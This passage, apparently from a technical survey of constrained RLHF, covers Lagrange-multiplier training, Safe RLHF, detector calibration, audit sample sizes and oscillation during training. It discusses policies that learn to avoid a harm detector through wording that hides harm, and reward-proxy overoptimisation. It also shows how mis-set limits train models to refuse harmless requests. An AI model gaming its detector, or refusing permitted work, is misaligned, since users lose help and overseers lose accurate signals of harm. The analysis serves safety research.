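With a KL penalty, each weight has only one best policy, so a fixed weight of 2.88 leads to the same best policy as a learned multiplier that settles at 2.88. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses the same uniqueness in a method that steers responses while the model writes them. Learning the multiplier provides a way to find the weight, and to find it again when something changes.

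Small changes can make an old weight wrong. Suppose a new version of the quality proxy scores the full answer 3 instead of 2. With the weight still at 2.88, the policy gives the full answer 23% of the time, and bringing that back to 10% would take a weight of 3.88. If the designer instead halves β to 0.5, the policy gives the full answer only 2% of the time at the old weight, and a weight of 2.04 would have been enough to hold it to 10%.

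Weights also become harder to tune as β shrinks. In the original example with β = 1, setting the weight 0.1 too low raises the share of full answers from 10% to 10.9%, and setting it 0.1 too high lowers it to 9.1%. With β = 0.1, a more typical value, the same errors move the share to 23% and 4%.

Without a KL penalty, no fixed weight λ makes the best policy within the limit score higher than every other policy. That best policy gives the full answer 10% of the time and the partial answer 90%, for an expected quality of 1.1. The full answer scores 2 − λ and the partial answer scores 1, so the highest-scoring policy always gives the full answer when λ is below 1 and always gives the partial answer when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, the two answers tie and every mixture of them scores the same.

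Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, attributes this to the fact that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, while a constrained one may not. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who plays the three moves at random, but only random play leaves that opponent with no way to profit by switching. Similarly, the right weight makes many policies look equally good, but only some of them stay within the limit.

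*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed weights single out a policy that solves the problem. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in the area between them. Choosing each permitted move with probability one half solves the problem. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the region with the larger weight forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same score, including the worst ones.

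Their remedy is to give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input, train it to respond well to any multipliers, and keep updating the multipliers after deployment. The agent then switches between extreme behaviours whose average over time meets the limits. In a larger version with four regions, all 100 test runs met every requirement. This suits a patrolling robot better than a chatbot. A language model run this way might give dangerous answers in full for a while and then withhold them for nine times as long, and the operator would need to keep the detector running throughout. In runs that still use a KL penalty, that penalty avoids the problem more simply.

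### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues believed their method, Safe RLHF, was the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with learning from human feedback. To collect this feedback, they selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates. The annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm, and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

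Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

The cost model learned from both the rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, Dai and colleagues minimised

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

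where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two fix the zero, as if annotators had also compared each response with an imaginary one that sits exactly on the border between harmful and harmless and has a cost of 0. A harmful response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is +2, but 2.13 if its cost is −2. On test data from the first round, the cost model classified 95.6% of responses correctly and picked the more harmful of two responses 74.5% of the time.

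Training started from Alpaca-7B and ran for three rounds. In each round, Dai and colleagues collected responses from the latest model, had them annotated, trained new quality and cost models, and then trained the policy with PPO. The previous round's policy became the new reference policy. They set the threshold at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

They updated the logarithm of the multiplier instead of the multiplier itself:

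ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − d)

This keeps λ positive without a cut-off, but it makes the multiplier slow to react when it is small. With their later-round setting of α = 0.04 and an average cost 5 above the threshold, one update raises λ by 22% if λ is 1, but by only 0.2% if λ is 0.01.

From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. Some attacks drew refusals that still contained harmful content. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer but, in explaining why, suggested a concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun. The third-round model refused without naming any weapon.

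Human labelers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's responses after the third round. Human judges also preferred the final model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its Elo ratings, which are computed from pairwise comparisons, were 364 and 238 points higher than Alpaca-7B's, respectively. These gains correspond to beating Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

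Dai and colleagues changed the prompts, the learned scores, the reference policy and the threshold between rounds, so we can't tell from the fall to 2.45% how much the multiplier contributed.

Two other experiments in the Safe RLHF paper support the way its signals were built. In one, annotators gave a single overall preference for the first-round responses, and ordinary PPO trained on those preferences improved helpfulness notably but harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. In the other, the output of a plain safety classifier replaced the cost model, and harmlessness again improved much less. A likely reason is that a classifier learns only whether a response is harmful, while the rankings also teach the cost model which of two harmful responses is worse. A policy that still gives mostly harmful responses needs that information to improve. The harmful-or-harmless labels matter too, because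 without them there is no basis for adjusting the multiplier and the method reduces to a fixed weight.

### Did adjusting the weight help?

To test whether learning the multiplier helps, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared these models' responses with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one measure at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. Dai and colleagues conclude that adjusting the balance during training handles the conflict better than fixing it in advance.

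That result is surprising because a better choice of weight cannot produce it. If a run with a weight of 1 has reached its best policy, no other policy can have both a lower cost and a higher quality after the KL penalty, because that policy would also score higher at a weight of 1. An ideal multiplier could settle between two of the fixed weights and strike a different balance between cost and quality, but it couldn't beat either of them on both.

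Something else must therefore explain the advantage. The fixed-weight runs may have stopped short of their best policies, and a weight that changes during training might lead to a better policy. GPT-4 may also have judged responses differently from the learned scores that guided training. Human judges had confirmed the main results, but GPT-4 was the only judge in this comparison, which covered one small model.

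The KL penalty may have differed as well. Safe RLHF applies half of it to the quality score and half to the cost, then divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. The penalty's strength relative to quality is therefore β(1 + λ)/2, which equals β only when λ is 1. At λ = 0.2 it is 0.6β, which lets the policy move further from the reference policy and could improve both quality and cost. If the fixed-weight runs used the full β, as in the ordinary training that Dai and colleagues describe, the two methods were optimizing different objectives.

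A comparison by Huang and colleagues favours fixed weights. They computed λ before training, held it constant, and trained Alpaca-7B on pairs of responses ranked by R − λC. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model with Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and safety. The fixed-λ models achieved the best trade-off between the two of all the methods tested, including the first-round model that Dai and colleagues had released. But Huang and colleagues had also replaced PPO with a simpler training method, which may explain the difference. The later runs of Safe RLHF by Peng and colleagues and by Chittepu and colleagues don't provide evidence about fixed weights.

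A cleaner test would take the final λ from a Safe RLHF run and train again from the same starting point with that value fixed, using the same algorithm and KL penalty. If the two policies were equally good over several seeds, the learned multiplier would be useful only for finding the weight. That would still save a lot of work, since Dai and colleagues needed seven training runs to try seven weights, and a different quality proxy or threshold might need a new weight.

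## Setting the threshold

With a learned multiplier, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight but still has to set the limit that the multiplier enforces. The designer usually has a tolerable rate of harmful responses in mind, say 1 in 100, but the constraint limits the share of responses that the detector flags. Because detectors miss some harmful responses and flag some harmless ones, the designer has to convert the tolerable harm rate into a limit on the flag rate.

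### From real harm to flagged responses

Let h be the share of the policy's responses that are harmful, and write TPR and FPR for the detector's true and false positive rates. Then

flagged rate = h · TPR + (1 − h) · FPR

The first term counts the harmful responses that the detector catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for h gives

h = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

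Suppose tests before training give a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02, and the designer limits flagged responses to 5%. A policy at that limit gives harmful responses (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 3.4% of the time. The table shows how often a policy at the same limit gives harmful responses if the TPR is lower on the trained policy's responses and the FPR hasn't changed.

| TPR on the policy's responses | Real harm when the detector flags 5% | Harm among the unflagged responses | Limit that would hold real harm at 3.4% |
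|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 37.5% | 35.5% | 2.3% |

If the TPR fell below 0.05, a policy could give nothing but harmful answers and stay within the limit.

The TPR can fall even if the detector hasn't changed. Suppose harmful answers come in ten equally common kinds and the detector flags nine of them. Training makes those nine kinds 90% rarer and doesn't affect the tenth. For every 10 harmful answers before training there are now 1.9, of which the detector flags 0.9, so its TPR has dropped from 90% to 47%. Harm has also fallen by 81%, so a lower TPR doesn't prove that training has failed, but it does mean that the old conversion no longer holds.

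Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a grader's accuracy depends on whose answers it grades. Two language models judged whether answers to exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were correct. Fiedler summarised each judge's accuracy as J = TPR − FPR. On mathematics, the better judge had a J of 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's. On biology, the same judge's J was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. In one biology comparison, correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made the more accurate model look less accurate, with high apparent confidence. These judges graded correctness, not safety, and two unrelated models may differ more than two stages of one training run. Still, error rates measured on the reference policy's responses may not hold for the trained policy's.

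A small J also magnifies every other error, because the formula divides by J. If a batch overstates the flagged rate by 1 percentage point, the estimate of h is off by 1.1 points when J is 0.88 and by 12.5 points when J is 0.08.

The designer therefore has to recalibrate d during training. At intervals, people label responses from the current policy. The designer uses these labels to re-estimate both error rates, then recomputes d with the first formula, setting h to the tolerated harm rate. The TPR is harder to estimate because harmful responses are scarce. A random sample of 1,000 responses with 3% harm contains about 30 harmful ones. If the detector flags 27 of those, the estimate is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.97.

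Labelling unflagged responses is an easier way to detect a low TPR. With 5% flagged, 100 unflagged responses contain 0.4 harmful ones on average if the TPR is 0.9, about 3 if it is 0.5, and about 36 if it is 0.1. Finding several harmful responses among the 100 is cause for alarm, but finding one is not, because that happens fairly often even with a good detector.

Lowering d can't make up for a detector that has become very weak. At a TPR of 0.1, the right limit is 2.3%, while a harmless policy would have a flagged rate of 2%. Telling the two apart requires a standard error of about 0.1 points, which takes about 22,000 responses. Retraining the detector on the policy's recent responses makes more sense.

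When harm is rare, the conversion is most sensitive to false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of content breaks the rules and a language model labels it with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of only 0.1%, yet the measured rate is 90% too high. According to the same paper, error rates from a convenient validation set can mislead if the labeller's mistakes cluster in particular kinds of content.

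The same problem affects a designer who tolerates harm in 1% of responses. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02, the right limit on flagged responses is 2.9%, of which false alarms account for about 2 percentage points. If the FPR is really 1%, this limit allows harm in 2.1% of responses, about twice what the designer intended. If the FPR is really 3%, even a harmless policy exceeds the limit.

### When false alarms alone exceed the limit

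Setting d to the tolerated harm rate is an easy mistake. With an FPR of 2% and a limit of 1%, even a harmless policy exceeds the limit if it keeps answering normally. The multiplier then keeps rising after the harm is gone, and the policy can lower its cost only by changing harmless answers.

Suppose the reference policy answers a harmless prompt normally half the time and refuses half the time. A normal answer has quality 2 and a refusal has quality 0. The detector flags 2% of normal answers at random and never flags refusals, and β = 1. Without a safety penalty, the best policy answers normally 88% of the time and has a flagged rate of 1.76%. To bring that rate down to 1%, the policy must refuse half the time, which requires a multiplier of 100. At a multiplier of 10, the average penalty is already 9 points for a harmful answer but only 0.2 for a normal one. Raising the multiplier from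 10 to 100 therefore mostly adds refusals of harmless requests.

Real false alarms follow patterns, so a policy can avoid them without refusing half of all requests. It can stop answering harmless questions that trigger them, such as how to kill a Linux process, or adopt wording the detector never flags, which may include wording that hides harm.

The 1% limit in this example is still technically feasible, because a policy that always refuses would meet it. If the detector also flagged more than 1% of refusals, no policy could comply and λ would grow without bound. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves this unbounded growth for a method that keeps a separate multiplier for each state, and treats a state as infeasible once its multiplier passes a chosen large value.

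*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2021) shows how an impossible limit can destabilize training. Its agents had to navigate a simulated arena, as characters in a video game would. One agent trained for 7.5 million steps under a rule it could not follow, never to touch the ground, and then for 2.5 million steps under a rule it could. The multiplier climbed throughout the impossible phase, the policy updates grew larger, the network that predicts future rewards diverged, and performance collapsed. Bounding the multipliers prevented the collapse.

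In another of their experiments, the agent handled each of five rules when they were imposed one at a time. With all five together, it learned to obey them but stopped trying to reach its goal. The equivalent would be a language model that refuses every request.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem in a language model. With a fixed weight of 30 on detected harm, all of the model's responses scored as safe, even to jailbreak prompts, but training also heavily penalised safe responses that were close to the border. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed in the unsafe region. A high weight is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but the designer has to find out what it achieves.

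The clearest sign that the limit d is too low is a multiplier λ that keeps rising while the flagged rate levels off above d. With flags as costs, λ can rise slowly enough to miss. In the example with the harmless prompt, a step size of 0.5 raises λ by less than 0.004 per update, so after 1,000 updates λ would be near 4 and the limit still unmet. Labeling the flagged responses shows whether the limit is too low. If most of them are harmless, raising λ further will mainly remove good answers. A rising refusal rate on ordinary requests also suggests that the limit is too low.

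Designers can also check the limit before training starts by running the detector on the reference policy's answers to plainly harmless prompts. If it flags 20 of 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for the false positive rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%, so a limit of 1% is too low.

The simplest remedy is to compute d from the formula instead of guessing it. A stricter cut-off for flagging can also help. If it lowers the FPR from 2% to 0.5% and the TPR from 0.9 to 0.7, the limit that corresponds to 1% harm falls from 2.9% to 1.2%, and false alarms make up 41% of it instead of 69%. However, more harmful answers then go unpenalised. Sending each flagged response to a second, slower detector can remove false alarms while lowering the TPR less, provided that the two detectors make different mistakes.

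Roy and colleagues fixed the agent that stopped trying by requiring it to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then met this requirement and all the rules. A language model could similarly be required to answer a minimum share of harmless requests, which resembles Han's separate limit on refusals. But this works only if the limits are compatible. If a policy must answer 95% of harmless requests normally and the FPR is 2%, its flagged rate on those requests will be at least 1.9%, so no policy can meet a 1% limit there. The added requirement at least makes the conflict visible, because without it the policy would have met the 1% limit by refusing requests.

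Another approach lets training loosen the limit while still penalizing violations. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, argue that designers often set thresholds wrongly because they can't test them in advance, and that many violations are undesirable but not catastrophic. Their method adjusts how fast the multipliers learn, so that a constraint softens when the agent can't meet it. It did better than the alternatives they tried in four simulated robotics tasks.

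*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes an explicit version, which it takes from earlier work on "resilient" constrained learning. The limit becomes d + u, where u is the amount of loosening, and training subtracts a charge of (w/2)u² from the objective. For a given multiplier, the best choice is

u = λ/w

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) states the general rule behind this formula, which is to loosen the limit until loosening it further would add as much to the charge as it gains. Since λ measures that gain and the charge rises at a rate of wu, the two are equal at u = λ/w. With w = 500, the multiplier in the harmless-prompt example would stop at about 3.7, the limit would loosen from 1% to 1.75%, and the policy would still answer normally 87% of the time.

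Loosening the limit is sensible when false alarms caused the problem, but the method does the same when the harm is real, because it uses only the detector's average. In a safety setting, someone should label the flagged responses before accepting a looser limit.

### How many responses to label

All of these checks rely on labels. In the most direct one, people label a random sample of the policy's responses and count the harmful ones, without using the detector. If 1% of responses were harmful, the probability of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Finding none in about 300 responses therefore supports a claim of "under 1%" at 95% confidence. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the claimed rate, so supporting "under 0.1%" takes about 3,000 responses with none harmful.

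A sample with some harmful responses can still support the claim of "under 1%", but it has to be larger. It takes 473 responses if one is harmful and 628 if two are. The auditors should fix the sample size and the pass mark beforehand, since adding responses until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

A sample of 300 responses protects against releasing a bad policy, but it often leads to rejecting a good one. A policy with a true harm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing 300 harmless responses. If the audit uses 2,000 responses and allows up to 12 harmful ones, the same policy passes 79% of the time, while a policy with a 1% harm rate still passes less than 5% of the time. Developers who expect a harm rate just below their tolerance should plan for the larger audit.

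The result applies to the prompts in the sample. If 5% of prompts are about weapons, about 15 of the 300 responses will be on that subject, and finding no harm in those 15 supports only the claim that the rate of harmful responses to weapons prompts is under 18%. A designer worried about a particular category needs 300 responses from that category to support the same bound as for the full sample. If labellers catch only 80% of harmful responses, finding none in 300 supports the claim that the overall rate is under 1.25%.

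Repeated audits also weaken the guarantee. Suppose developers audit ten checkpoints, each with a true harm rate of 1%, and release the first that passes. Each audit has a 5% chance of a false pass, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes falsely is 40%. Developers can avoid this by testing the checkpoint they intend to deploy on a fresh sample.

A low flagged rate can't replace human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in deployed agents handling transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of responses, the true defect rate is between 29% and 56%. The study presents this range as an illustration, because nobody had measured the judge's false positive rate, and its true positive rate was calculated from types of defect rather than single turns. In one case the judge flagged nothing, and the study concludes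 that without independent human labels, a flagged rate of 0% puts no bound on the true defect rate.

The held-out test in HC-RLHF can't replace human labels either, because it checks only the detector's scores.

Detector readings can nevertheless make a labelled sample go further. One of the methods that Fiedler tested, called PPI++, starts from the harm rate in the labelled sample and corrects for luck in the draw:

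estimate = labelled harm rate + w · (flagged rate on a large unlabelled sample − flagged rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose 3% of the labelled responses are harmful and the detector flags 5.5% of the labelled responses, but only 5% of 10,000 further responses. The labelled sample probably contains slightly too many harmful responses, and giving the difference between the two flag rates a weight of w = 0.6 lowers the estimate to 2.7%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method's confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as they were supposed to, even with poor judges. The method needs labelled responses from the model being evaluated, so each new stage of the policy requires some new labels.

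### How far to push the quality proxy

A threshold on the quality proxy raises a different problem, because the proxy's units mean nothing by themselves. Roy and colleagues mention earlier robotics experiments that first ran training without constraints to see what range of costs to expect. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets a minimum for helpfulness in a similar way. It measures the average helpfulness scores of the reference policy and of a greedy policy, which picks the best-scoring response each time, and requires the trained policy to score at least 70% of the way from the first average to the second. With averages of 1 and 3, the minimum would be 2.4.

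The greedy policy shows that such a minimum can be reached, at least on the training data and when no other limit applies. But a reachable score may lie beyond the proxy point, the score past which raising the proxy makes responses worse. Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find that point and use it as the threshold.

The researchers' GPT-2 models read up to five turns of an everyday conversation in the DailyDialog dataset and wrote the next turn. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the reply's wording matches what the person in the transcript said, allowing for synonyms. The other was an intent score, which was 1 if a classifier put the model's reply and the person's in the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise. In place of human judgement, the researchers averaged six other automatic measures, three for overlap with the real reply and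 three for length and variety of wording.

"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" first trained policies on each reward alone, with five seeds per reward and no KL penalty. Each reward's proxy point was the reward value at which the evaluation score peaked. To find a joint proxy point, the paper fitted a smooth surface to the evaluation scores from all ten runs as a function of both rewards. The surface was highest at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. This point was a prediction from the fitted surface, since no run had to pass through it.

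They then compared four ways of using those two values as targets.

| Variant | What training does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Penalises the squared distance from each target, with fixed weights | Scored below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| μ-PPO | Stays close to the reference policy while each reward reaches at least its target | Did well, but the intent score drifted past its target |
| All-PPO | Maximises both rewards, with each target as a cap | Stayed under the caps, but the multipliers swung widely and the evaluation score suffered |
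| ξ-PPO | Stays close to the reference policy while each reward equals its target | Had the best evaluation score at the end, slightly ahead of μ-PPO |

Both μ-PPO and ξ-PPO also beat ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The comparison was fair in tuning effort, since Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs each to tune their weights, as many as they had used to find the proxy points. They attribute the advantage to weights that adjust during training. But ordinary PPO was not set up to stop at the two targets, so stopping there may explain much of the gain. PPO-SAT did use the targets, so its weaker result than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO is better evidence for adjustable weights.

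Running ξ-PPO again with both targets 10% lower and 10% higher tested whether the proxy points were good thresholds. With low targets, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off too early. With high targets, training put too little weight on the KL distance and pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful, and the final score was worse. The joint proxy point also gave better results than the pair of values found separately. A 10% error in the METEOR target is about 0.023, which is nearly half the range the score covered when a policy trained on METEOR alone (about 0.18 to 0.23). The higher targets may have been out of reach, which would make this another example of an infeasible threshold.

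Moskovitz and colleagues also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long as in their tuning runs. ξ-PPO, the constrained version, is designed to stop at a target, and it held up better. However, one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the normal length. That run's METEOR score fell below the target, and its evaluation score fell too.

Finding proxy points this way takes many training runs, so the researchers tried searching within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only evaluation scores and no gradients. With two thresholds, the method keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle. It discards the worst pair and tries a point on the opposite side of the other two, going further if that works well and pulling back if it doesn't. For each new pair, ξ-PPO trained until it reached the targets or had used an eighth of the run, and the researchers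 then used the evaluation score to rate the pair.

The search matched or beat tuned PPO in 256,000 training steps, while PPO took about 1.4 million including its ten tuning runs. The search sometimes settled on a local maximum instead of the best one. The starting triangle also had to be close to the reference policy's scores, because random starting points led to pairs that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the range of workable pairs was small, so the first triangle had a fair chance of containing a good one. The method also outperformed PPO with a third reward, BLEU, which compares wording with the real reply. But BLEU was already one of the six measures behind the evaluation score, so that test was less independent than the others.

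The evidence from these experiments is limited because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, the replies were a sentence or two long, and neither reward was a model of human preferences or a safety detector. The evaluation score is the weakest part. Moskovitz and colleagues chose its measures so that overoptimisation would appear, and say they did not intend it to model human preferences. In one sample, a doctor has just told a patient with a sore throat that an examination is needed. The μ-PPO model continued with "What's wrong with your food?", which scored 0.67, while ordinary PPO's equally odd reply scored 0.64. The results show that stopping at a measured peak preserves whatever the evaluation measures, but not that people would prefer the responses.

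### The same method with learned rewards

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO in a setting closer to ordinary practice, with Alpaca-7B as the policy. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judgement and trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on 30,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled. To set the threshold, they trained with PPO several times, noted where the gold score began to fall, and chose the most cautious value.

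The constraint held the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Response length also varied more unpredictably than with any other method tested. The paper concludes that the proxy score alone may not be enough to show when overoptimisation begins.

Suppose the proxy gives a score of 2 to both a concise, correct answer and a long, padded one. Every mixture of the two averages 2, so training may still shift the policy from one to the other while the threshold holds the proxy's average fixed.

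Their measurements suggest why the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves. They sorted responses by whether every token was reasonably likely given the proxy's training data, and compared each response with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of pairs when the responses passed that test and 58–62% when they didn't. Responses that failed became more common as training went on. This is the same problem as a falling TPR, except that the proxy is a quality score rather than a detector.

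The test has its own limits. Dai, Chen and colleagues compared ξ-PPO with their own method, which penalises tokens that are very unlikely under the proxy's training data and which achieved the highest gold score. They used a single reward, so there was no joint proxy point to find. They also changed how the algorithm bounds its multiplier because their runs had fewer updates. Better tuning might have made ξ-PPO steadier, but it wouldn't stop different responses from sharing the same proxy score.

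Thresholds on quality therefore need fresh human judgements during training, as thresholds on harm do. A modest number of evaluations can be enough. Moskovitz and colleagues evaluated each run 20 times to fit their surface, and it kept its general shape when they used only 5. Developers who already have people label a few hundred responses for harm at a checkpoint can ask them to compare the quality of those responses with that of the previous checkpoint's. If quality falls while the proxy stays at its target, the developers should stop training or retrain the proxy.

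## Why training oscillates and how to damp it

Training can oscillate around the threshold d instead of settling, even when d is well chosen. The multiplier λ depends on how harmful the policy has been so far, and the policy takes time to adjust to λ, so corrections tend to arrive late.

Suppose a dangerous prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The full answer has quality 1 and cost 1, and the refusal has quality 0 and cost 0. With β = 0.1 and d = 0.1, the right multiplier is about 1.22. The table shows a run that starts at λ = 0 with step size η = 5 and trains the policy to its optimum before each λ update.

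| Update | λ | Full answers | Next change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | +4.50 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 0% | −0.50 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 0.7% | −0.47 |
| 8 | 1.03 | 41.7% | +1.59 |
| 9 | 2.62 | 0% | −0.50 |
| 12 | 1.13 | 21.5% | +0.58 |
| 13 | 1.71 | 0.1% | −0.50 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 23.4% | +0.67 |

At the start the policy always gives the full answer, so λ jumps to 4.5 and the policy switches to refusing every time. After that, λ falls by only 0.5 per update, because a policy that never gives the full answer is just 0.1 below the limit. Seven updates later, λ has fallen so far that the policy gives the full answer 42% of the time, and λ jumps again. The swings vary in size but don't die out. Three updates after the table ends, the policy gives the full answer 37% of the time.

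λ falls even more slowly when the limit is stricter. With d = 0.01, the first update takes λ to 4.95, and then it drops by 0.05 per update. The policy refuses almost every time for about 70 updates before λ gets near its right value. If training ends before then, the deployed model is far more restrictive than the limit requires.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw oscillation or overshoot in most of their tasks, in which simulated robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. In their plots, λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. The update rule causes this lag because it raises λ for as long as the cost is above the limit, so λ peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit.

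### Good averages, bad last iterates

The policies in the example give the full answer 6.6% of the time on average over updates 1 to 16, which is within the 10% limit. But the policy at update 16 gives it 23.4% of the time, compared with 7.3% one update earlier, so whether the deployed model meets the limit depends on where training happens to stop.

The average is well behaved because λ keeps a running total of the violations. Each update adds η(cost − d), and the rule that λ can't go below zero only ever makes it larger. After T updates, therefore,

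average cost − d ≤ (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

If η = 0.5 and λ goes from 0 to 5 over 1,000 updates, the average cost is at most 0.01 above the limit, however much the individual policies varied. Standard convergence proofs show that the average quality over training also approaches the best achievable within the limit, but they don't guarantee anything about the last iterate.

One could deploy the average itself by keeping every checkpoint and picking one at random for each request. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that any single policy in the mixture may violate the limit badly and that this approach takes a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, 1,000 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model would fill 14 terabytes.

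Averaging the checkpoints' parameters into one model uses fewer resources, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rules it out for large models. The average is easy to compute, but a network with averaged parameters won't necessarily behave like the average of the networks. Even in the two-response example, the policies from updates 9 to 16 give the full answer 7.9% of the time on average, while a policy with the average of their log-odds gives it 0.3% of the time.

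Averaging over random seeds can also hide oscillation. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height under a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several seeds, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met it. A plot of one run is therefore more informative than a smooth mean curve, especially if it shows λ and the flagged rate together.

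### When the swings grow and when they die out

Let x be the amount by which the policy's average cost exceeds its value at the solution, and y the amount by which λ exceeds its right value. In the simplest model, called a bilinear game, a high λ pushes the cost down and a high cost pushes λ up:

x ← x − ασy

y ← y + ασx

Here α is the step size, σ measures how strongly each quantity affects the other, and both updates use the old values. Squaring the new values and adding them gives (1 + α²σ²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²). With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the distance grows about 0.5% per step and about 145-fold over 1,000 steps, while the point (x, y) circles the solution about once every 63 steps. In a real run the growth eventually stops, because λ can't fall below zero and no more than 100% of responses can be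 harmful.

Li and colleagues use this game to argue that ordinary primal-dual training may fail to settle in safe RLHF. However, the game leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards one particular distribution. If that pull has strength μ, the policy's update becomes

x ← x − α(μx + σy)

For σ = 1 and μ below 2, each step now multiplies the distance by √(1 − αμ + α²). This factor is less than 1 when α < μ, so small enough steps converge. The result for the bilinear game carries over only when the KL penalty is weak relative to the step size. With no KL penalty, a run does not converge at any step size under this update.

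The order of the two updates also matters. If a run updates the policy on a batch of responses and then updates λ with the cost of the same batch, both updates use old values, as in the case above. If the run instead updates λ first and trains the policy with the new value, the factor becomes √(1 − αμ), which is below 1 for any positive μ as long as the steps aren't very large. The table shows roughly how the distance changes over 1,000 steps with α = 0.1 and σ = 1.

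| KL strength μ | Policy first, then λ from the same batch | λ first, then the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 145 | × 1 |
| 0.05 | × 12 | × 0.08 |
| 0.1 | × 1 | × 0.007 |
| 0.2 | × 0.007 | × 0.00004 |

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, recommend updating λ first and note that this needs no extra computation, since the measured cost is the same either way. Updating λ first isn't enough when the penalty is very weak. At μ = 0.01, 61% of the original distance would remain after 1,000 steps, and the noise in each batch would keep causing new oscillations.

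Li and colleagues also built a small example with a KL penalty, one prompt and two responses, in which the policy may give the higher-quality response at most 30% of the time. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and λ, ordinary updates failed to converge. The same calculation reproduces this. If λ lags by one batch, updates converge near the solution only when the step size for λ is smaller than β divided by the variance of the cost, or 0.05/0.21 ≈ 0.24. At 0.6, the distance from the solution grows by about 2% per update. A step size of 0.2 would have converged, though slowly, and so would updating λ first. The example therefore shows that ordinary updates are fragile, not that they can't work.

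A run that fully optimises the policy between updates of λ removes the delay on the policy's side, but it can still overshoot. The best policy's average cost changes with λ at the rate

−Var(cost)/β

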